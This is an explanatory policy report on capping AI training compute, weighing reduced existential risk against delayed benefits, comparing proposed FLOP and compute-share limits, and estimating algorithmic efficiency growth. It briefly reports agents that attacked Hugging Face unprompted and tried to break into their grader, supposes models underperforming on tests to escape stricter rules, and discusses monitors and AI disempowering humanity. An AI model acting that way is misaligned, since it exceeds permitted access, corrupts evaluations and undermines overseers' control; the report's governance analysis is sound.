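# Capping AI training compute: existential risk reduced against capability lost

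## What a compute cap is and what must be weighed

A compute cap is a binding limit, set by law or agreement, on the computation that developers may use to train AI models or do AI research. A government could apply one to each training run, to all of a developer's computation, to the share of a developer's computers used for research, or to the chips themselves. Supporters want a cap because it would delay AI systems powerful enough to escape human control, and they hope researchers and governments would use the extra time to make such systems safer. The delay would also postpone the benefits of more capable AI, in medicine for instance. The case for a cap therefore depends on how long the delay would last and how valuable it would be, both of which have to be estimated.

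### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

To train an AI model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it while a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the car's speed.

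*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law starts to impose extra duties, would take roughly 1,000 of these chips a year at full speed. The compute used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to the same paper.

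A model's capability depends on its design, data and training methods as well as on compute. Improving these yields more capability from the same number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it serves as a single measure of capability. If a developer uses 10 times as much compute as it used for its previous model and has doubled its efficiency since then, the new model has 10 × 2 = 20 times the effective compute. It should be about as capable as a model trained by the old methods with 20 times the old compute.

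Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the growth between them. In the example, the base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 2 is about 0.3, which add up to 1.3, the logarithm of 20. Compute therefore accounts for 1/1.3, or about 77 percent, of the growth. This fraction is the compute share of progress. The example's numbers are invented, and researchers have to estimate the true share.

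A limit written in FLOP directly restrains the amount of compute used in training, but not algorithmic efficiency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute limits, concedes that better architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer training right at an unchanging limit would have eight times the effective compute after three years.

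### Why regulators reach for compute

Despite that weakness, compute is a practical thing to regulate. A developer can calculate its training compute cheaply and estimate it before the run begins, and Heim and Koessler add that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Evasion is also discouraged because a developer that reduces its compute to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model.

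Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their supply chain is concentrated, so governments can track new chips as they leave the factory, and power consumption can help locate those already in use. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* counts this dependence on one very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to hold capabilities back.

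Regulators cannot track algorithms the way they can track chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that American methods reach Chinese developers through espionage, blog posts, and conversations at San Francisco house parties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips, but it relies on interviews and whistleblowers to verify the research restrictions, and these are much less reliable than an inventory of hardware.

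Chips can be counted, but a count may miss some. ChinaTalk mentions smuggling as one route by which American chips get to China. Heim and Koessler admit that there is also no standard method for measuring a model's training compute, though they think the details matter little while the largest runs grow fourfold a year. Their more serious reservation is that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, since some models trained with a lot of it pose little danger and some small ones could pose a lot.

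### Caps and reporting thresholds

The best-known compute limits in law impose duties on developers who exceed them, but exceeding them is not in itself unlawful. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Limits of this kind are reporting thresholds or, more broadly, regulatory triggers.

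A compute cap requires developers to stop any training run that would exceed a set amount of compute. A scheme can also regulate runs below the cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above one level and require approval and monitoring for runs between that level and a lower one.

Much of the scholarly support for compute thresholds is for using them as triggers rather than caps. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to select models for further scrutiny, not to be an end in itself. Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, although they accept precautionary measures on that basis if regulators can lift them later. Triggers and caps rely on the same crude proxy, but mistakes do more harm under a cap. A harmless model that crosses a trigger takes its developer some extra time for paperwork and tests, whereas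 a cap would keep the world from having that model, at least for a while. Arguments for triggers therefore do not automatically justify caps.

One alternative is to restrict models by their capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers this to compute caps. He would have regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without a matching improvement in safety. This rule would target the danger more directly, but regulators would have to rely on tests, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the primary threshold on the ground that they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. Testers also need a model to test, whereas inspectors can know a run's compute budget before it starts. A compute cap is cruder,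 but it can apply before training begins, which matters if the dangerous step may be the training itself or the developer's own first use of the model.

### What existential risk means here

Scher and colleagues distinguish enormous harms from advanced AI that humanity would survive, such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment, from the worse danger that AI systems become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. That could plausibly end in extinction, either because the systems intend it or because they pursue goals that don't include human survival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar definition, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This report uses "existential risk" to mean the probability of such an irreversible outcome, and "catastrophe" to mean the outcome itself. The usual explanation for how it might happen is misalignment, in which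 developers train a system toward one set of goals but it ends up with others.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at 10 percent or more, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt, so their selection of estimates may well lean high.

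### How the question became practical in 2026

Proposals to slow AI down had circulated since at least 2023, mostly without effect. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. At about the same time, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate "pacing" of AI development possible (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk also said that development should slow, while President Trump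 pushed back (AP, *The problem with slowing down AI*). By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (The National, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*). That same month, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a concrete plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, to cap the share of compute that companies devote to making models more capable. There is still no agreement on a cap. Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is too little and wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

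### The decision rule

What these people disagree about can be set out as a comparison. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay the time at which developers reach a given level of capability. A cap is one such intervention, and its delay is the extra time before a stated capability level arrives, compared with a world that has no cap. The cap is worth having if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, times what is at stake, exceeds the yearly loss from later capability, times the years of delay. In symbols:

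(p₀ − p₁) × V > L × D

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the cap, and p₁ is the probability with it. V is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, L is the loss from each year that advanced capability is delayed, and D is the delay in years.

A catastrophe is permanent, so V includes the whole human future, or as much of it as one thinks should count. The world can recover from a delay, but some people will die before the benefits arrive. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and L includes losses like that one.

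Dividing both sides by V and D gives (p₀ − p₁)/D > L/V. The risk reduction per year of delay must exceed the yearly loss as a fraction of what is at stake. If each year of delay loses a thousandth of V, it must also cut the probability of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The rule simplifies in at least two ways. First, it counts the full loss from delay even in futures where a catastrophe would wipe out the delayed benefits anyway. The expected value is (1 − p₁)(V − LD) with the cap and (1 − p₀)V without it, so the exact condition for the cap to be worthwhile is (p₀ − p₁)V > (1 − p₁)LD. The correction hardly matters when p₁ is small, but when p₁ is large the simple rule can reject a cap that meets the exact condition. Second, the rule leaves out harms that do not grow with the length of the delay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive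 information and that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian abuse. If such harms are large, they belong on the right-hand side.

V and L must also be in the same unit. Gan models both the catastrophe risk from a single AI company and the services its customers would lose, but chooses not to convert one into the other. That is defensible in a model, but a government deciding whether to impose a cap makes the conversion anyway, if only implicitly.

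To use the rule, one needs five estimates.

1. The compute share of progress. The more of the growth in effective compute that comes from using more compute, the longer the delay when a cap stops that growth.

2. The effect on algorithmic research. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates two effects of a cap accordingly: it blocks large training runs outright, and it may also lengthen the time until developers can build a dangerous system below the limit.

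3. Displacement. A company that cannot train bigger models still has its researchers and its money, and may turn them toward better algorithms. Whatever extra progress results is algorithmic displacement, and it shortens the delay.

4. Unbound developers, meaning companies or states to which the cap does not apply or on which nobody can enforce it. If they continue at full speed, the delay may last only until they catch up, and a less careful developer may then be in front, in which case p₁ could even exceed p₀. They may not keep their speed, however. Some of them learn from the leaders, for example by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a slower leader gives them less to learn from.

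5. The value of a delay, which covers both the risk that each extra year removes and the benefits it forgoes. Time does not make AI safer by itself; somebody has to use it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and makes good sense now that the models are worth studying. Gan locates the main unknown in the same place, in how much protection a month of safety research produces. Nobody has measured it, and a regulator would have to write the rules before finding out.

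## Deciding what to cap and at what level

All five estimates depend on which computation a cap covers and how high lawmakers set it. The main designs limit either the size of a single training run or the share of its computers that a company may use to make models more capable. Rival proposals limit the models' capability or the risk they pose, instead of compute.

### Limits on a single training run

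The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely. A training run here means any process that adjusts a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from a huge body of data, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds.

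The limit for post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect would also count as post-training. Without that provision, a company could use another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve its strongest existing model, which was built with far more compute than the treaty allows.

The draft treaty would also count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This would prevent developers from arguing that operations on numbers with fewer digits should count for less because chips perform them faster. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

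*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these levels with those in three looser proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both put the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence for runs from 10²⁵.

Miotti and colleagues also limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly that of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre limits it to 10²⁰. A developer would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days at Aguirre's maximum speed, but would need more than three years at the speed Miotti and colleagues allow. A year-long run at that slower speed would reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so for runs of ordinary length their speed limit is stricter than their limit on total compute.

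The table compares the limits on total training compute with the compute used to train five models. Scher and colleagues give the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The figures for the other three are rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed limit | Model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) | |
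| 10²³ | Ban on larger post-training runs (Scher and colleagues) | |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on larger runs (Scher and colleagues) | |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) |
| 10²⁵ | Ban on larger runs (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing begins (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |
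| 5 × 10²⁶ | | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) |
| 10²⁷ | Ban on larger runs (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect many developers beyond the few at the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, were trained with four and five times that much compute, and Grok 4 with about 500 times as much. A limit of 10²⁵ would let DeepSeek repeat either of its runs but would stop OpenAI from repeating its GPT-4 run. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed every model in the table. That is twice the compute used for Grok 4, so if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would have reached the limit about six months after Grok 4, in early 2026.

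None of these bans would take existing models away from their users. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI applications they already have, and object only to training stronger models.

### Limits on a company's share of compute

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, would let a company use at most 15 percent of its compute on capabilities. They count anything that makes models more capable: experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Work that advances both safety and capability counts in full. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. It would have to cut the compute it uses for capability research by more than three-quarters, and could use the freed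 chips to serve customers or do safety research.

To show that it was complying, a company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, on which model and data, and whether the output feeds into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Because companies own several generations of chips, the hours each job used would be converted into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and newly delivered racks. It would then publish the breakdown, and an independent auditor would verify it.

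The audit is useful beyond this proposal because, under almost any restriction, a company could comply on the chips it declares and cheat on chips it hides or misreports. Larsen and Dean therefore think verified disclosure would help nearly every plan for slowing AI down, including plans built on safety standards.

The sorting is the weak point, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capability work. Serving a customer does not normally count, but it does if the company later trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. Engineers may use the same coding agent to write a safety test and to speed up the training software. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little as long as no job on the permitted side brings large capability gains. But someone still has to judge those gains, and a company knows far more about its own research than an auditor does. The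 broad definition also constrains safety research that happens to improve models, because that research must compete for the same 15 percent.

An earlier plan from the same group is meant to avoid such judgements. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. Auditors would mainly check that the research was public. A company that used the safety research share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

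Only 5 percent would remain for private capability research, a third of what Larsen and Dean would allow. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that the published safety research would yield capability gains worth another 5 percent.

But publication could make the safety research worse, because a company would be reluctant to use its production code in experiments it had to publish and might study something less realistic instead. Lifland and colleagues would start with a floor of about 5 percent, exempt code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. They would raise the floor to 25 percent once the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress.

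The customer floor has a loophole too. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have it generate training data, and buy that data. Lifland and colleagues would close the loophole by barring companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do.

### How the two kinds of limit differ in practice

A company with a million H100s running at an average of 40 percent of full speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. That fleet would be large but believable, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

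A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, if it were the only rule, would keep the company from building a larger model without reducing its research budget. The company could do about 12,000 runs a year at the maximum size and test a new idea in each. It could also use thousands of copies of its existing models as research assistants, because running a model (inference) is not training.

Under a 15 percent share limit instead, the same company would have 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for all its capability work, including experiments and automated assistants, compared with 8 × 10²⁷ at the 64 percent share in Larsen and Dean's example. The limit would constrain all of its research, but the company could still use the whole allowance for one training run nearly twice as large as Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would permit.

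Scher and colleagues try to cover what a per-run limit misses. They would restrict research and require runs above 10²² FLOP to use only training methods on an approved list. They concede that if someone has already trained a model that can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it, which calls for more invasive measures.

That exception may soon matter a great deal. Business Standard reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to speed up its own development as soon as 2027. If he is right, a law that governs only the size of training runs would not cover one of the main sources of progress.

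A share limit has a different weakness, because the allowance grows with the fleet. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company could do as much capability research as before once it owned 4.3 times as many chips, which would take a little over two years if it doubled its fleet every year. Large companies would also keep their lead over small ones. A company using 15 percent of a million chips can do more research than a rival using 64 percent of 100,000.

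Lifland and colleagues add that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and better models could help with safety research.

### Limits on capability or risk

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a limit based partly on how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that might come next. To score it, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms over a text of N tokens:

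log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

This is also called the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for models with new skills in mathematics and cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the right token rose from 37 percent to at least 45 percent, which looks small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

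Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to pass an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example of a milestone, reported in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is an alternative to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki has not specified a first level or a starting date. He expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. Exame notes that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling.

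A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP limit because it would cover both more chips and better pre-training methods, either of which can lower a model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit.

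Mint's *Explained* lists four flaws that Pachocki concedes in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are not comparable, and OpenAI's figures come from a sample of its internal code. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture progress after pre-training, even though letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in capability.

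The most damaging of these flaws for a binding limit seems to be that perplexity ignores later training. A company at the ceiling could keep improving the same base model through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The unknown floor also makes it hard to choose a safe level. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and the limit would depend heavily on what they were.

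The outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 relies on supervision. According to Common Dreams and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks before training, internal use and release. Government agencies or approved outside bodies would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block a model based on the results.

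Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. After training a markedly stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) mentions narrow exemptions for safety and alignment tests. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

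Lifland and colleagues consider a similar rule with a far longer wait, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. They point out that the rule would sacrifice little if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's 60 to 90 days is too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

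A waiting period also lets human researchers and older models keep working. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has likewise continued small-scale research while delaying its next model.

The other dispute is over tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so case-by-case review would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

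Lifland and colleagues would ideally go further than Amodei and limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and each company would have to keep its risk below a maximum, for example 1 percent a month. This would reward companies for anything that makes AI safer, whereas a compute cap rewards them only for going slower. But the estimates would be subjective, so companies would try to influence them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. Lifland and colleagues think a compute limit that is the same for everyone would be harder to abuse in these ways.

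The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, is simpler. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. The permanent ban would require a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone finishes building it.

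Scher and colleagues face the same problem, because they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability. In their treaty, they therefore presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the compute limit is in effect the working definition of what the treaty forbids.

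### Choosing the level and changing it later

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore choose a low limit, because one set too high could be disastrous. But a limit set too low causes the yearly loss L in the decision rule for as long as it stays too low. Their caution is easier to defend if officials can raise the limit once they have good evidence that it is too strict.

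The treaty would make the limit difficult to change. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that could act only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If they disagreed about a new limit, the old one would stand. Algorithms would meanwhile improve as far as the research restrictions allowed, making the old limit more permissive. A deadlock would therefore tend to favour whichever government wanted the looser limit.

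Percentages are easier to change in small steps. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government track capabilities with a combined benchmark score and adjust the required shares accordingly. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests to avoid stricter rules, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks. In an emergency, the government could raise the customer floor to 100 percent, which amounts to a pause. But companies might have stockpiled training data before the pause to use once it ended.

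Pachocki's limit would move only when developers reached a safety milestone. Scher and colleagues also list conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A milestone makes the length of the delay depend on the safety work that is supposed to justify it. But someone has to decide when developers have met it, and companies waiting to train their next model will press for early approval.

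## Estimating how much of AI progress comes from compute

The first of the five estimates is the share of AI progress that comes from compute. Researchers disagree about this share, mainly because their figures for annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold.

### Splitting the growth

If training compute grows by a factor of g_T a year and efficiency by a factor of g_A, then

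ln(yearly growth of effective compute) = ln g_T + ln g_A

compute share of progress = ln g_T / (ln g_T + ln g_A)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 15 is 2.71, so compute's share of the growth, measured in logarithms, is 1.61/2.71, or 59 percent. The table repeats the calculation for three higher estimates of efficiency growth.

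| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Compute share | Pace left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% | 53% |
| 16× | 80× | 37% | 63% |
| 60× | 300× | 28% | 72% |

Pace in the last column means the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute, as a percentage of its growth without a cap. The column assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate when compute stops growing. This may well be false, because researchers need compute for experiments and some methods only help in large training runs.

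The shares depend less on the exact growth rate of compute than on that of efficiency. If compute grows fourfold instead of fivefold, each share falls by only three or four percentage points. But the shares are averages over many years and may not describe the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues warn that public data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In such a year, the compute share is close to zero, and a limit on the size of training runs would have prevented little of the progress.

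### Where the efficiency figures come from

The threefold figure is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They gathered data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating each one's performance to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate covers only pre-training.

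With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho also concedes in his Epoch AI essay that the model assumes all companies have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly wrong. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that growth could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the model estimates. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse.

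Other estimates are still close to threefold. Byrnes (2026) cites two in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*. Amodei put the figure at about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of the cost of using open models found efficiency growth of about threefold after subtracting the fall in hardware prices. Amodei's figure is only a guess, but he has access to data that outsiders cannot see.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. The group therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and found the capabilities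 and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

To separate compute from efficiency, they wrote a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Within a family of models that a company trains in different sizes by the same recipe, b is constant, so the differences between the models reveal k. The group had enough data for three such families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. With that value they could calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose at the frontier, which was by 0.297 a year. When b rises by that much, a developer can reach the same C with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

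The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The first two give efficiency growth of 5× and 4× a year, which would mean compute accounts for 50 and 54 percent of progress. Llama 3.1 gives 20× and a compute share of 35 percent, because extra compute raised capability less in that family, so the method attributes more of the overall progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. With the statistical uncertainty in each family included, their range for efficiency growth is 1× to 50× a year.

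Their scale also provides a way to check compute's share without estimating compute growth. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data alone would have raised it by about 0.3. That leaves 46 percent of the rise for compute, almost the same as the 47 percent in the table. But the group's range for the contribution of algorithms and data is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute's share could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 percent.

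### Catching up and moving ahead

The 16-fold and 60-fold figures measure how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Scher (2025) calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It differs from frontier progress, which is how quickly better algorithms raise the highest capability anyone has reached, for a given growth in compute.

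Catch-up is easier to measure. Scher sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gives more weight to the levels he trusts more is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

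The slowest of the individual lines falls about twofold a year and the fastest about 30,000-fold, and several are based on only two or three models. A commenter on the post suspected that the high numbers came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, since almost any later model would look efficient next to them. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the weighted average and the same 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that Scher had to leave out many proprietary models, such as OpenAI's o1, because he lacked good compute estimates for them. MIRI's summary of the work gives his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

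Catching up is probably faster than moving ahead because followers can learn from a model that already exists. They can distil it or use it to generate training data, and they at least know that the goal is attainable. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 percent of the compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation would not have helped anyone build a model better than the teacher.

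Which rate to use depends on what a cap has to delay. Before anyone has reached the dangerous capability, developers have no stronger model to copy. The shares of 37 and 28 percent are probably too low for this case, because they combine leaders' compute growth with followers' efficiency growth. Once someone has built a dangerous model, the catch-up rate determines how soon others can build a similar one below the cap.

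Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times the compute that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, a developer could match it within the treaty's limit after 5.7 years. This would take 2.2 years if the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and 1.5 years if it fell 60-fold. The treaty would restrict research to prevent this. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters of chips. He thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

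### Adding reinforcement learning and reasoning

The most cited estimates predate the developments that now matter most. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* covers progress only up to 2023, before companies began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. The two 2025 analyses include some reasoning models, so they capture part of the gain. But companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so no one can properly calculate the efficiency of post-training.

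A separate 2025 estimate by Ho and Arden Berg suggests that the first reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as conventional models would have done with ten times the training compute. Anthropic informally estimates that efficiency in post-training grows threefold a year, but gives no reasoning for the figure.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the efficiency of all of training, including post-training, grows about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. With compute growing 5× a year, that guess puts compute's share of progress at 41 percent, and the interval puts it between 70 percent (at 2×) and 29 percent (at 50×). Ho admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed it next to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5× for all of training, which would put compute's share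 at 56 percent, but they still used 3× in their own calculations.

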